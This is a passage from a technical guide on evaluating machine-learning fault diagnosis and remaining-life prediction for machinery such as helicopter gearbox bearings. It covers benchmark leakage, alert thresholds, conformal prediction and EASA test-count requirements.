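Laboratory machines also tend to run at steady speeds and loads. In a plant these vary continuously, and changes in speed can hide the pattern of a fault, according to *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025). Testing at a few fixed speeds may miss this. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) left one operating condition at a time out of the training data and found that accuracy often fell at the highest speeds and loads. On one data set from a Chinese university, it was 82% at the middle of three speeds and 67% at the highest. They conclude that the model works well within the range of conditions it has seen and badly outside it. But on another data set, which ran from 20 to 80 turns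 a second, accuracy was only 57% at 40 turns, although the training data covered speeds on both sides.

Benchmarks include few healthy machines, although nearly all machines in a real fleet are healthy. A model trained on the Case Western data, which includes only two healthy bearings, cannot learn how much healthy bearings differ from each other. It may classify an unusual but sound bearing as damaged, and a test on the same two bearings would not reveal this.

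The labels can be doubtful too. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) labels the Cincinnati bearing run without a measured fault condition. The first 55% of the run is class 0, the next 25% is class 1 and the rest is class 2, and the paper calls these labels proxies. A model that predicts them correctly is identifying how far the run has progressed, which is related to damage but is not the same thing. Plant labels come from repair records, which have a different weakness. If a mechanic replaces a bearing as a precaution and nobody cuts it open, the record does not show whether the bearing was damaged.

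The last gap comes from good maintenance, which replaces most parts before they fail. Suppose an operator replaces a type of bearing every 2,000 hours, and 4 out of 100 fail before then. The other 96 still work when they are removed, so at hour 1,500 each had at least 500 hours left, but nobody will know exactly how many. Statisticians call such histories censored.

If developers drop the 96 censored histories, the model learns only from the four weakest bearings. If they count each removal as a failure, the model learns the replacement schedule. It can then predict 500 hours left at hour 1,500 whatever the bearing's condition, and it would score well on test data labelled the same way. It is more accurate to treat the 500 hours as a minimum for the bearing's remaining life. A prediction of 300 hours is then wrong, but nobody can check a prediction of 900. None of these approaches provides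 evidence about bearings older than 2,000 hours, which an operator needs to justify a longer replacement interval.

### Remaining life and NASA's simulated engines

The standard benchmark for predicting remaining useful life is C-MAPSS, a set of engine histories that NASA generated with a computer simulation of a large turbofan. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) explains that the program simulates wear by changing the engine's flow and efficiency, and records one snapshot of the sensors per flight. The training histories run to failure, but the test histories stop earlier, and the model being tested has to predict how many flights are left.

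C-MAPSS has four subsets, which *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator* (2025) lists by difficulty. The easiest, FD001, has 100 training engines, 100 test engines, one operating condition and one fault mode. The hardest, FD004, has six operating conditions and two fault modes. *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) uses only FD001, to save time and money.

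*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) follows the usual scoring. The label is

R = min(T − t, 125)

where T is the flight on which the engine fails and t is the current flight. An engine with 200 flights left gets the label 125, because early wear is hard to see in the data. This is reasonable for training, but an output of 125 then means "125 or more". The researchers also score only one prediction per test engine, based on its last 30 recorded flights. The result does not show whether the predictions would have settled down early enough for a planner to order parts.

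The usual score also pools engines with different failure modes. C-MAPSS does not record which of the two faults each engine in FD003 and FD004 has, so *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) infers the fault by grouping engines with similar sensor histories. Any score for a single fault then depends on that grouping.

Leakage also affects these data. Shamim and colleagues trained the same network on C-MAPSS, the Cincinnati bearings and a hydraulic test rig, splitting the windows in several ways. Careless splits could raise fault-classification accuracy from a genuine 20–60% to 99.9%. To prevent this, they cut each record into long chunks and assign whole chunks to training or testing. Windows then cannot overlap across the split, but the method does not keep each engine or bearing in a single set. All the chunks of the Cincinnati run come from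 the same bearings, so the network is still tested on bearings it was trained on.

NASA's newer set, N-CMAPSS, simulates complete flights, including climb, cruise and descent, based on real flight recordings. It is more realistic but has far fewer engines. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists three subsets, each with three to six test engines. Cheng and Miao compared the methods of 15 earlier N-CMAPSS studies and found that eight used only the subset DS02, which has three test engines. The studies also differed in their input sensors, window lengths and caps on the label. One study used every reading, several used one in ten or one in a hundred, and another used one in a thousand. Cheng and Miao conclude that the studies' results should not be ranked against each other.

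When Cheng and Miao lowered the cap from 52 to 38 flights on the subset DS04, the typical error of the same type of network fell from 6.90 to 4.25 flights, only because the task had become easier. They also report the lowest test error that each network reached during 50 rounds of training. A developer with a real engine could not choose when to stop training this way, because it requires the test answers.

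All of these engines are simulated. A good score shows that a model can learn how simulated engines wear, but real engines may wear differently.

### Do larger models carry over to new machines?

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on many data sets and then adapt to a particular task. In maintenance, developers hope that a model trained on data from many machines will need little data from the next one. Zou and colleagues built such a model around a language model with three billion parameters and combined ten public bearing data sets. When they split the combined data at random, the model identified the right fault 99.40% of the time.

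Zou and colleagues then left one whole data set out of training at a time. Accuracy on the excluded set was below 50% in nine of ten cases, and was 20% on the XJTU-SY bearings. The model was better at telling healthy from faulty, getting 63% to 91% correct. They say it cannot yet diagnose new machines reliably.

Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026), in *FreqCondNorm*, found a similar pattern with a smaller model trained on bearings, a gearbox and C-MAPSS engines. The model scored 99.2% on the Case Western data when it had trained on other runs from that set, and 24.7% when it had not seen the set. It reached 82.1% on another unseen bearing set, which has only 117 labelled samples, but 9.9% on the gearbox. Pretraining also did not help it predict remaining life. Its average error on C-MAPSS was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary network without pretraining.

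A few examples from the new machine seem to help a great deal. Zou and colleagues gave their model five labelled samples of each fault under up to three operating conditions, and accuracy on XJTU-SY rose from 20% to 96%. Across the ten data sets, it ranged from 57% to 100%. However, they balanced the samples by fault and condition, not by bearing, so the model may have been tested on bearings it was trained on. The approach also requires the operator to already have examples of each fault, and for a critical gearbox there may be none.

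These are moves from one test machine to another. Moving to a working plant, with varying loads and natural damage, is probably harder.

### An offline protocol

A sound offline test imitates how people will use the model. The steps below are based on these findings and use the imaginary gearbox bearing from the statement of intended use as an example.

1. Freeze the intended use. Before looking at any results, the developers fix the statement of intended use and add the score that would count as success. Otherwise they can look through the results for a task that the model happens to do well.

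2. Split by physical unit. All recordings of one bearing go either to training or to testing, and the developers cut them into windows only after that. They also calculate any scaling or averages from the training data alone. If nobody recorded which bearing was fitted when, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor. Splitting by groups of neighbouring sensors or by whole machines is safer, since a sensor also picks up vibration from nearby bearings.

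3. Split by time and site. The model trains on older records and faces newer ones, as it will in service. If the operator plans to use it at other bases or on other helicopters, at least one whole base stays out of training. This can leave very few damaged bearings for the test, and the developers should report that number instead of hiding it behind thousands of windows. At Ottawa, for instance, up to 240 test windows came from just eight bearings.

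4. Tune without the test set. The developers choose the model's settings, the alert limit and the moment to stop training with a separate set of bearings. Suppose that 20 versions of a model are equally good, and that their test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developers pick the version with the best test score, that score will be about 7.5 points too high on average.

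5. Compare the model with a simple rule. An alert at a kurtosis of 10 would have caught both damaged Cincinnati bearings. A neural network has to give earlier warnings or fewer false alerts than such a rule to justify its complexity. The rule's limit deserves the same careful tuning as the network. A random forest is another useful comparison, as it beat the network on two of the four data sets that Vieira and colleagues used.

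6. Report each failure mode and operating condition separately, with the number of physical units behind each figure. An average would have hidden the cage faults at Ottawa. Where a combination has no data, such as outer-race damage at full load, the report should leave a visible gap.

7. Give the final test set to someone independent. This person keeps the answers, runs the frozen model once and records the result. If the developers then change the model, they need new test data. Public benchmarks cannot play this role because anyone can download the answers. With a pretrained model, the independent person also has to check what it has already seen. Zou and colleagues note that an earlier foundation model, UniFault, took its adaptation samples from its own pretraining data.

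### What a perfect offline test cannot show

Even if developers follow every step, the test covers only the kinds of damage in the recordings. If no gearbox in the data had a cracked cage, the test can't show whether the model would detect one. The recordings also contain few real failures, and a model that detects all five damaged bearings in a test could still miss a substantial share of them in service.

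An offline test also uses data that has already been collected in full. In service, a sensor can come loose, a download can fail, or an analyst can open the alert a week late. The test accounts for these problems only if the developers add them, and even then they have to guess how often each one happens.

The maintenance credit itself also limits offline testing. The old recordings were made when mechanics inspected the magnetic plug every 25 hours and removed bearings at the first sign of metal. If the operator extends the interval to 100 hours, some bearings will keep running with damage that the old inspections would have caught. The recordings contain few or no examples of that later stage because mechanics removed the bearings before they reached it.

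## Error measures and acceptance thresholds

An offline test produces rates, but an operator has to plan for a number of alerts and missed faults per year. Three measures link the test results to those yearly numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of checks on healthy machines that end in an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real damage. If the test was realistic, sensitivity and the false-positive rate should be similar in service. Precision will usually be much lower, because damage is far more common in test data than in a fleet.

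### What a 1% false-positive rate means for a fleet

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 gearboxes, two develop a fault each year. A model that checks every gearbox once a day detects 95% of faults and raises a false alert on 1% of its checks of healthy gearboxes. These results would look good in a paper.

In a year the model makes 36,500 checks, nearly all of them on healthy gearboxes, so it raises about 365 false alerts. The two faults produce 1.9 true alerts on average, counting one per fault. Precision is therefore

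1.9 / (1.9 + 365) = 0.5%

and an analyst has to work through about 190 alerts to find one damaged gearbox. Overall accuracy gives no hint of this. If each fault takes 18 days to develop, the fleet has a damaged gearbox on 36 of its 36,500 gearbox-days, and a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time.

| False-positive rate per check | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
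| 1% | 365 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 37 | 5% |
| 0.02% | 7 | 21% |
| 0.005% | 2 | 51% |

For one alert in five to be true, the fleet can have 7.6 false alerts a year, or about one in every 4,800 checks (0.02%). A benchmark with only two healthy bearings cannot measure a rate that low.

These figures treat each check as independent, but a gearbox that looks unusual today will probably look unusual tomorrow. If false alerts come in runs of ten days, the 365 flagged checks amount to about 36 investigations, and one investigation in 20 finds damage, which is a higher rate than these figures suggest.

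Correlation also weakens an obvious remedy, alerting only after two flagged checks in a row. If checks were independent, this would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and leave about four false alerts a year. If a healthy gearbox flagged today has a 50% chance of being flagged again tomorrow, the rate falls only to 0.5%, and about 180 false alerts a year remain.

The same problem affects sensitivity. A model that catches a fault on only 26% of daily checks would find 95% of faults within ten days if the checks were independent (1 − 0.74¹⁰). But a model that misses a fault because the damage barely changes the vibration will probably miss it on all ten days. Developers should therefore replay whole machine histories in order, and count faults found and investigations started instead of individual checks.

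In service, an operator can measure precision by following up every alert, but sensitivity is much harder to measure. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on point machines, which move the rails at a railway junction. The model, trained on data from one machine on a test bench, checked 58,407 movements of 28 machines on a working metro. It flagged 178 movements, and experts confirmed all of them as anomalies, so precision was 100%. Nobody had labelled the other 58,229 movements, so the only figure for missed faults was the bench result of 0.12%.

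### Choosing the alert limit by cost

Lowering the alert limit raises sensitivity and the number of false alerts together, so someone has to choose a balance. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use the standard rule from decision theory. Let p be the probability that a gearbox is damaged, C_false the cost of opening a healthy one and C_miss the cost of leaving a damaged one in service. Correct decisions carry no extra cost. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) · C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p · C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

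p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If an unnecessary inspection costs $5,000 and a missed fault costs $495,000, the operator should inspect whenever the probability of damage is above 1%.

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability, and a model's raw output often isn't. Because damage is rare, developers may train a model on equal numbers of healthy and damaged examples. An output of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1 if half of all gearbox-days involve damage. In the invented fleet, only about one in 1,000 does, so the odds are 9 to 999 and the probability is about 0.9%, which is low enough to wait under the cost rule.

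### Fixing the limit on missed detections first

A safety engineer can object that nobody should trade a safety limit against money. If the price of an inspection rises tenfold, the cost rule moves the threshold from 1% to 9%. A gearbox with a 5% chance of damage then keeps flying, although it is as dangerous as before. The rule also needs a price for the deaths that a missed fault could cause, and the operator saves money on inspections while others bear that risk. In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues accept a limited number of false positives but no missed failures where a failure may be catastrophic. Elsewhere, they write, it can be cheaper to let a machine fail occasionally.

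The usual reply is to fix the limit on missed detections first and then minimise false alerts within it. Suppose the safety assessment for the invented fleet allows one missed fault in 20 years. With two faults a year, that is one in 40, so sensitivity must be at least 97.5%. The 95% model misses one fault every ten years, so it fails this requirement however few false alerts it raises. The developers can lower its alert limit until its sensitivity reaches 97.5%, or build a better model. Among the versions that pass, they choose the one with the fewest false alerts, and this is the only choice that money affects.

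Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive such a limit from a safety objective. The example is a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign on 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A neural network examines 12 images on the way to the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. A failure therefore takes at least seven misses. If the misses are independent and each image has a miss rate m, the probability of failure is

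Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which means a sensitivity of at least 90% per image.

The binomial formula assumes that errors on successive images are independent, but successive images of one sign are very similar. In the worst case, whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12. The system would then miss 10% of signs, 500 times the objective, even though the network met its limit. Pai accepts that the images are correlated but argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. For a gearbox, developers should therefore also test the limit on whole faults during development, because a good result on separate checks could hide the same problem.

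Setting the limit on missed faults first still leaves some trade-off. A model that raised an alert on every check would never miss a fault but would be unusable, so any workable limit above zero accepts some risk. But this decision is made openly in the safety assessment and does not change with the price of an inspection. False alerts also affect safety, because unnecessary work on a healthy machine can damage it, so the acceptance criteria need a limit on them too. If no setting satisfies both limits, the model is not good enough for that use.

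### Scoring predictions of remaining life

A model can underestimate or overestimate remaining useful life. If it predicts 80 hours for a bearing that would last 100, the operator replaces the bearing early and wastes 20 hours of its life. If it predicts 120 hours, the bearing may fail before the planned repair. Mean squared error, the usual measure in machine learning, penalizes both errors equally.

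The score that researchers commonly use with C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated engine data, treats them differently. It comes from a 2008 competition. With d as the predicted life minus the true life, in cycles (flights), each engine's score is

s = e^(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (d < 0)

s = e^(d/10) − 1 if it is on time or late (d ≥ 0)

and lower is better. A prediction that is 20 cycles early scores e^(20/13) − 1 = 3.7, and one that is 20 cycles late scores e² − 1 = 6.4. The late error counts about 1.7 times as much. This is a mild penalty if early means a wasted part and late means an engine failure in flight, and nothing about a particular machine justifies the constants 13 and 10.

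The exponential also gives a few large errors enormous weight. One engine predicted 100 cycles late adds about 22,000 to the total, as much as 3,400 engines that are each 20 cycles late. Ramasso and Saxena point out in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* that the competition summed the scores without dividing by the number of engines, so totals from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. The winning team capped its predictions to reduce the risk of a late penalty. The runner-up's average error on the final test set was 15.4 cycles, smaller than the winner's 16.2. Ramasso and Saxena conclude that there may be no universal measure and that users should choose one to suit their application.

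The score also ignores when the prediction was made. An error of 20 cycles hardly matters with 200 cycles left, but it can be fatal with 10 left. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues proposed measures that account for this.

The prognostic horizon is the time between the first sufficiently accurate prediction and the end of life. For this measure, the permitted error is a fixed fraction α of the total life. Suppose a gearbox fails at hour 1,000 and α is 5%, so a prediction may be wrong by 50 hours. At hour 700 the model predicts 370 hours, and the truth is 300, which is outside the limit. At hour 800 it predicts 240 hours, and the truth is 200, which is inside. If the later predictions also stay inside, the prognostic horizon is 200 hours. (The prognostic interval, by contrast, is a property of the damage, not of the model.)

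Alpha-lambda accuracy is stricter than the prognostic horizon because the permitted error shrinks as failure approaches. It requires the prediction to be within a fraction α of the true remaining life at a chosen fraction λ of the time from the first prediction to the failure. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the prediction must be within 10% of the true remaining life at the halfway point. If the model makes its first prediction at hour 600 and the failure occurs at hour 1000, the halfway point is hour 800. The true remaining life is then 200 hours, so the prediction must be between 180 and 220 hours. The model's prediction of 240 hours fails this test, although it was good enough for the prognostic horizon.

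Both measures allow a tighter limit on late errors than on early ones. If the model outputs probabilities for a range of possible lives, the developers can also require that a minimum share of the probability falls within the limits. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues link these choices to the operation. The time needed for a repair determines λ. If it takes 50 hours to obtain and fit a part, even a perfect prediction made 40 hours before failure comes too late. The cost of unnecessary work influences α, and the consequences of failure help to set the minimum probability.

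### Calibration and conformal prediction

A planner who reads "200 hours left" also needs to know how far wrong that estimate might be. Many models therefore give an interval or a probability. These are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, damage should turn up in 10% of the cases given a 10% probability, and 95% intervals should contain the true remaining life 95% of the time.

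Conformal prediction is a way to calibrate the output of almost any model by measuring its errors on machines that it has not trained on. For safety, the useful result is a lower bound, a number of hours that the gearbox will very probably outlast. It takes five steps:

1. The developers train the model and freeze it.
2. They take n other gearboxes whose failure times they know. These are the calibration units.
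3. For each one, they record a single prediction at the same stage, such as the first alert, and calculate how late it was: predicted life minus true life.
4. They sort these n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position (n + 1) · 0.95, rounded up.
5. They subtract that error from every new prediction.

With 19 calibration gearboxes, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the developers pick the largest error. If that error is 60 hours, a new prediction of 200 hours becomes "at least 140 hours".

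If the new gearbox comes from the same population as the 19 others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the latest prediction. The chance that it is the new one is 1 in 20, so the bound holds with a probability of 95%. With 18 calibration gearboxes, the chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so even the largest error is not enough for a 95% bound. Under the formula, the bound would be the 19th of 18 errors, which doesn't exist. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 calibration units, and a 99% bound needs at least 99. Thousands of windows from three gearboxes do not help, because they are not separate draws from the population.

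The 95% is also an average over all sets of 19 gearboxes that the developers might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an "unlucky" set can give poor coverage. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set. For 19 gearboxes, this distribution implies a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the bound will hold for fewer than 90% of future gearboxes. With 99 gearboxes, the chance is about 2.5%.

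In *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals*, Diao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a two-sided version to the C-MAPSS engines. Their network predicts a middle value and an interval that should contain the true remaining life 80% of the time. On the easiest subset, the interval contained it only 59% of the time. They then measured how far the true lives in the calibration data fell outside the intervals, and widened every interval by the same amount on both sides. This raised coverage to 80%, with intervals averaging 34 cycles wide.

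The results were worse under new operating conditions. When a plain version of the network was trained on engines with one operating condition and tested on engines with six, its uncalibrated 80% interval contained the true life only 26% of the time. Retraining on some of the new engines raised this coverage to 81%. When the network was instead moved from six conditions to one, coverage after retraining was 60%. Calibration then raised it to 91% but doubled the interval's average width from 25 to 50 cycles. An operator therefore needs run-to-failure data from the new conditions before relying on the interval there.

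The study's conditions are also more favourable than those of a real application, because the calibration samples are windows cut from engine runs, not independent engines. An 80% interval is too weak for a safety decision, because if errors fall equally often above and below the interval, one engine in ten fails before the lower bound.

*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) used a different statistical method to produce 95% intervals, which contained the true remaining life 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the time in three scenarios. The paper suggests removing a compressor when the lower end of the interval reaches the safety threshold, rather than when the middle prediction does. The rule is sensible if the interval is also reliable for the failure in question.

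### When good average coverage hides a rare fault

Suppose that 98% of gearbox failures are slow wear and 2% are fast cracks. A lower bound that holds for 97% of the worn gearboxes and none of the cracked ones still holds for 95% overall (0.98 × 0.97). The overall figure alone does not show that the bound is useless for cracks, which leave the least time to react.

Singh and colleagues found an extreme case in data on the air-pressure systems of Scania trucks, where 1.7% of the records are failures. For a classifier, conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of an interval. The set for a truck can contain "healthy", "failing", both or neither. The researchers aimed for sets that contained the right label 90% of the time and met this target overall. But with one type of model, the sets contained the right label for only 0.8% of the failures. Nearly all the calibration records were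 healthy, so the healthy records determined the cut-off.

The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. Doing so raised coverage of the failures to 89.8%, but many sets then contained both labels. Under the researchers' rule for passing uncertain cases to people, technicians had to review 34.1% of cases. At that rate, the invented fleet would need more than 12,000 reviews a year.

Prediction intervals for numerical values can also have good coverage on average but poor coverage within a subgroup. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) reports intervals that covered 91.8% of steels on average but only 75.8% of the strongest quarter. Calibrating each strength group separately brought coverage to between 91.7% and 93.9% but made the intervals 12% wider.

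Rare failure modes often have too few recorded failures to calibrate separately. A 95% bound for a mode needs at least 19 failures of that mode, and *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) recommends about 100 calibration points per group for a stable estimate. An operator with three cracked gears on record cannot produce such a bound for cracks. Pooling them with 200 worn gears would produce a bound, but it may not hold for cracks. If the operator does not know which failure mode a gearbox has when the model makes its prediction, it is safest to use the lowest bound among the modes not ruled out.

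In their point-machine study, Ci and colleagues calibrated their label sets on half of the test movements, all from one bench machine of each type. Even with more than 100 movements, the guarantee applies only to further movements like those on the bench machines, not to movements on the metro's 28 machines. They also do not report how often the sets contained the right label.

### Acceptance criteria fixed before the test

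The developers, the operator and, for a maintenance credit, the regulator should agree on the criteria before the final test. Pai's requirements are a good model for the wording because each is a single sentence with one measure and one number. Those for the network follow from the safety objective for the whole system.

Each criterion also needs a confidence level, because a poor model can pass a small test by luck. At 90% confidence, a model just below the required standard would pass no more than one test in ten. This level largely determines how many damaged machines the test needs.

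The table below is a template with illustrative numbers for the hypothetical gearbox bearing. The operator wants to extend the interval between plug inspections from 25 to 100 flight hours. The limit on missed detections is looser than the 97.5% sensitivity in the fleet example because the plug inspection every 100 hours remains as a backup.

| Measure | Limit | Confidence level | Subgroup | Consequence of failing |
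|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detections, per damaged bearing | At most 10% | 90% | Outer-race flaking, in each load range | No credit; plug inspection stays at 25 hours |
| Bearings with at least 30 flight hours between the first alert and the unsafe condition | At least 90% | 90% | Highest load | No credit with a 10-hour review interval |
| False alerts, counted as investigations | At most 8 a year per 100 gearboxes | 90% | Each base | Back to development; nobody may raise the alert limit just to pass |
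| Damage actually present when the model gives a probability of about 1% | At most 2% of cases | 90% | Each base | No cost-based decisions from the output |
| Bearings that outlast the lower bound on remaining life | At least 95% | 90% | Each failure mode, with its own calibration bearings | Planners see the alert but not the hours |
| Bearings whose halfway prediction is at most 10% late or 30% early | At least 80% | 80% | Highest speed and load | Planners see the alert but not the hours |

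If a subgroup has too few damaged bearings to reach the confidence level, the model fails that criterion for the subgroup, even if it made no errors there. The operator can then narrow the intended use to exclude the subgroup or collect more evidence.

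## Physical fault tests and what a few real failures can prove

The criteria for the imaginary gearbox bearing allow at most 10% missed detections, at 90% confidence. The developers must therefore test the model on at least 22 damaged bearings in each load range, and it has to detect every one. A model that misses 10% of faults has a 9.8% chance of detecting 22 in a row. Old recordings rarely contain that many damaged bearings, so someone has to damage bearings on purpose or find damaged ones in service.

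### Where damaged parts come from

Safety-critical parts often show wear but rarely fail, because mechanics remove them early. After a fatal crash, the Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) studied one such part, a gear in the main gearbox of the Airbus EC 225 LP and AS 332 L2 helicopters. It reported that fewer than 10% of these gears reached their planned operating time before mechanics rejected them. Yet between 2001 and 2016 there were only 29 known cases of spalling, in which the bearing surface inside the gear flakes away.

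The most direct remedy is a seeded fault. A technician grinds a notch into a gear tooth or burns a pit into a bearing race, fits the part to a test rig and records the vibration. The tester then knows exactly where the damage is and how large it was at the start. EASA expects a company to repeat the test if the notch never starts the intended damage, if the technician damages the part too much, or if something else on the rig wears out and distorts the vibration. But a missed detection is a valid result, and the company has to keep it.

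A slower method is to run a healthy part under heavy load until damage develops naturally. Tests run for other purposes sometimes produce such damage by accident. When Airbus Helicopters tested the strength of the EC 225 LP's gear teeth at 1.35 times the highest load possible in flight, two bearings in the gearbox spalled, and the magnetic plug raised an alarm both times.

Equipment trials use the complete machine. For example, a mechanic can unbalance a helicopter's shaft by a known amount and check how the monitoring system responds. Flying with a cracked gear would be too dangerous, so trials are limited to mild, reversible faults. Trials on several aircraft also show how much the signal varies between them, which tests on a single rig cannot show.

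Teardown findings come from parts that operators remove anyway. A laboratory cuts the part open, measures the damage and compares it with the last recordings. Parts removed without an alert are especially valuable because they can reveal missed detections. Airbus Helicopters did not cut open any gears scrapped at overhaul, so nobody knows whether any had cracks beneath the surface.

### Direct and indirect evidence

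For a maintenance credit, EASA wants evidence that damage with a repeatable, detectable vibration always precedes the failure, and that the system turns this vibration into a warning early enough. The first claim matters because even a perfect model can't warn of a gear failure if the vibration doesn't change beforehand.

Direct evidence comes from faults in the equipment itself: service experience with the same or a similar helicopter, tests with natural or seeded damage, and trials on the aircraft. Indirect evidence includes the origin of the technique, its record on other machines, and calculations of how damage should change the vibration. A technique's success at finding damaged bearings in wind turbines is indirect evidence for its use on a helicopter gearbox, but a credit also needs direct evidence.

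A fault found in service can replace a test only if it is equally informative. The company has to know how bad the damage was at each recording and how long the part could have kept running, or fill the gaps with other tests. Most service events don't provide all of this information because the mechanic removes the part as soon as the alert is confirmed.

EASA also warns against using the same test to measure how fast damage grows and to validate the model. To measure damage growth, engineers may use high loads and a part with a seeded fault, either of which can change the vibration. Validating the model requires realistic vibration, which usually means testing a complete gearbox or the helicopter itself.

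### How early the warning has to come

The rule for lead time is

prognostic interval ≥ 3 × review interval

so that at least three reviews of the data fall between the point at which damage is clearly detectable and the point at which the helicopter is unsafe. EASA told the FAA that the factor of three comes from structural inspections, which generally aim for three chances to find damage before it causes a failure. An application with "enhanced" performance needs a factor of six. The draft had asked for ten.

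Suppose a company runs four flaking bearings from the first clear sign of damage to the limit of safe operation, which takes 90, 120, 150 and 210 flight hours. If the next bearing to fail in service comes from the same population, it has a one-in-five chance of reaching that limit sooner than all four did. The company therefore divides the shortest time, 90 hours, by a safety factor of two and claims a prognostic interval of 45 hours. Reviews every 15 hours, which EASA describes as good industry practice, then just satisfy the standard rule. Enhanced performance would require a review every 7.5 hours.

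The three-review rule tolerates only one missed review. If the damage becomes detectable just after a review, the next reviews come 15, 30 and 45 hours later, and the last falls at the very end of the safe period, leaving no time to act. An alert at hour 30 leaves 15 hours, which is also the longest delay that EASA would allow in this example.

In response to manufacturers' questions, EASA said that the factor of three does not cover differences in how fast damage grows. If load or temperature is known to speed up the damage, the company has to measure the effect and allow for it separately.

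The company doesn't have to run every part to destruction. It can stop the test after a set period and claim only that period. If it continues and the damage becomes harder to detect or reaches a stage that engineers can no longer predict, EASA treats that stage as the failure.

### How many tests EASA expects

Companies can use an established method to decide how many tests they need, or propose their own. Otherwise, EASA suggests these numbers of direct evidence data points, each normally a separate test on different parts:

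| Class of the application | Catastrophic if undetected | Hazardous if undetected | Major if undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The class depends on how well engineers understand the application and how much margin it has. With standard performance, a complex application is in Class 1 and a non-complex one is in Class 2. Enhanced performance moves either up one class, and so can an independent inspection that could find the damage on its own.

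To count as non-complex for detection, the application must use proven sensors and standard processing, and its indicator values must clearly separate healthy parts from damaged ones. The vibration must be a known consequence of the damage, and the damage must become easier to detect as it grows. To count as non-complex for damage growth, the longest time to failure under similar conditions must be at most ten times the shortest.

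The required numbers of tests apply separately to damage growth and to detection, so a Class 1 application for a catastrophic failure could need 14 tests. The company may already have growth data from setting the old inspection interval. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association feared a "huge financial and time effort" and proposed 5, 4 and 3 detection tests for catastrophic failures. EASA refused, replying that its numbers were "already very low".

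Machine-learned alerting has to pass the same demonstration as a plain threshold, but the numbers in the table are based on three assumptions: the system uses no novel processing technique that nobody has experience with, each review interval contains several chances of detection, and damaged parts look more and more different from healthy ones. A company with a new kind of neural network therefore can't simply take seven from the table. EASA gives no replacement number and expects the company to judge whether it needs more tests.

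### What seven detections out of seven prove

Suppose that a model detects a fraction p of all faults. If the tests are independent, the chance that it detects all n faults in a series of tests is pⁿ. To find the lowest sensitivity that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 7, the result is 65%. A model that misses a third of all faults would pass all seven tests about 6% of the time, so a perfect score does not quite rule out such a model.

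| Tests, all detected | Lowest sensitivity at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If a model detects six faults out of seven, the test shows only that its sensitivity is at least 48%. To show at least 90% with one miss, a company needs 46 tests, compared with 29 with no misses.

The formula also requires independent tests. Seven recordings of one damaged gearbox count as one test, for the same reason that thousands of windows from three bearings amount to little more than three training examples. Testing seven gearboxes with identical notches made in the same workshop is better, but still provides little evidence about natural damage of other shapes.

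In its draft, EASA asked for a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence for each recording. The manufacturers called this unrealistic with five to seven tests, and the arithmetic supports their objection. EASA's switch to a qualitative judgement made the guidance consistent, but seven tests are still as weak a statistical sample as before.

### How so few tests can be enough

Counting detections discards most of what a test measures. If the alert limit is 6, indicator values of 6.1 and 60 both count as detections, but the second leaves far more margin. Seven tests can support a much stronger claim when engineers use the values themselves.

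Suppose the indicator averages 12, with a standard deviation of 2, across seven gearboxes damaged to the point where the company claims the damage is detectable. The average is then three standard deviations above the limit of 6. If the values follow a normal distribution, the margin needed to show 90% detection with 95% confidence from seven samples is 2.76 standard deviations, according to statistical tables, so these tests pass. Recording only that all seven were detected would show just 65% detection at the same confidence. Showing 99% detection would need a margin of 4.64 standard deviations.

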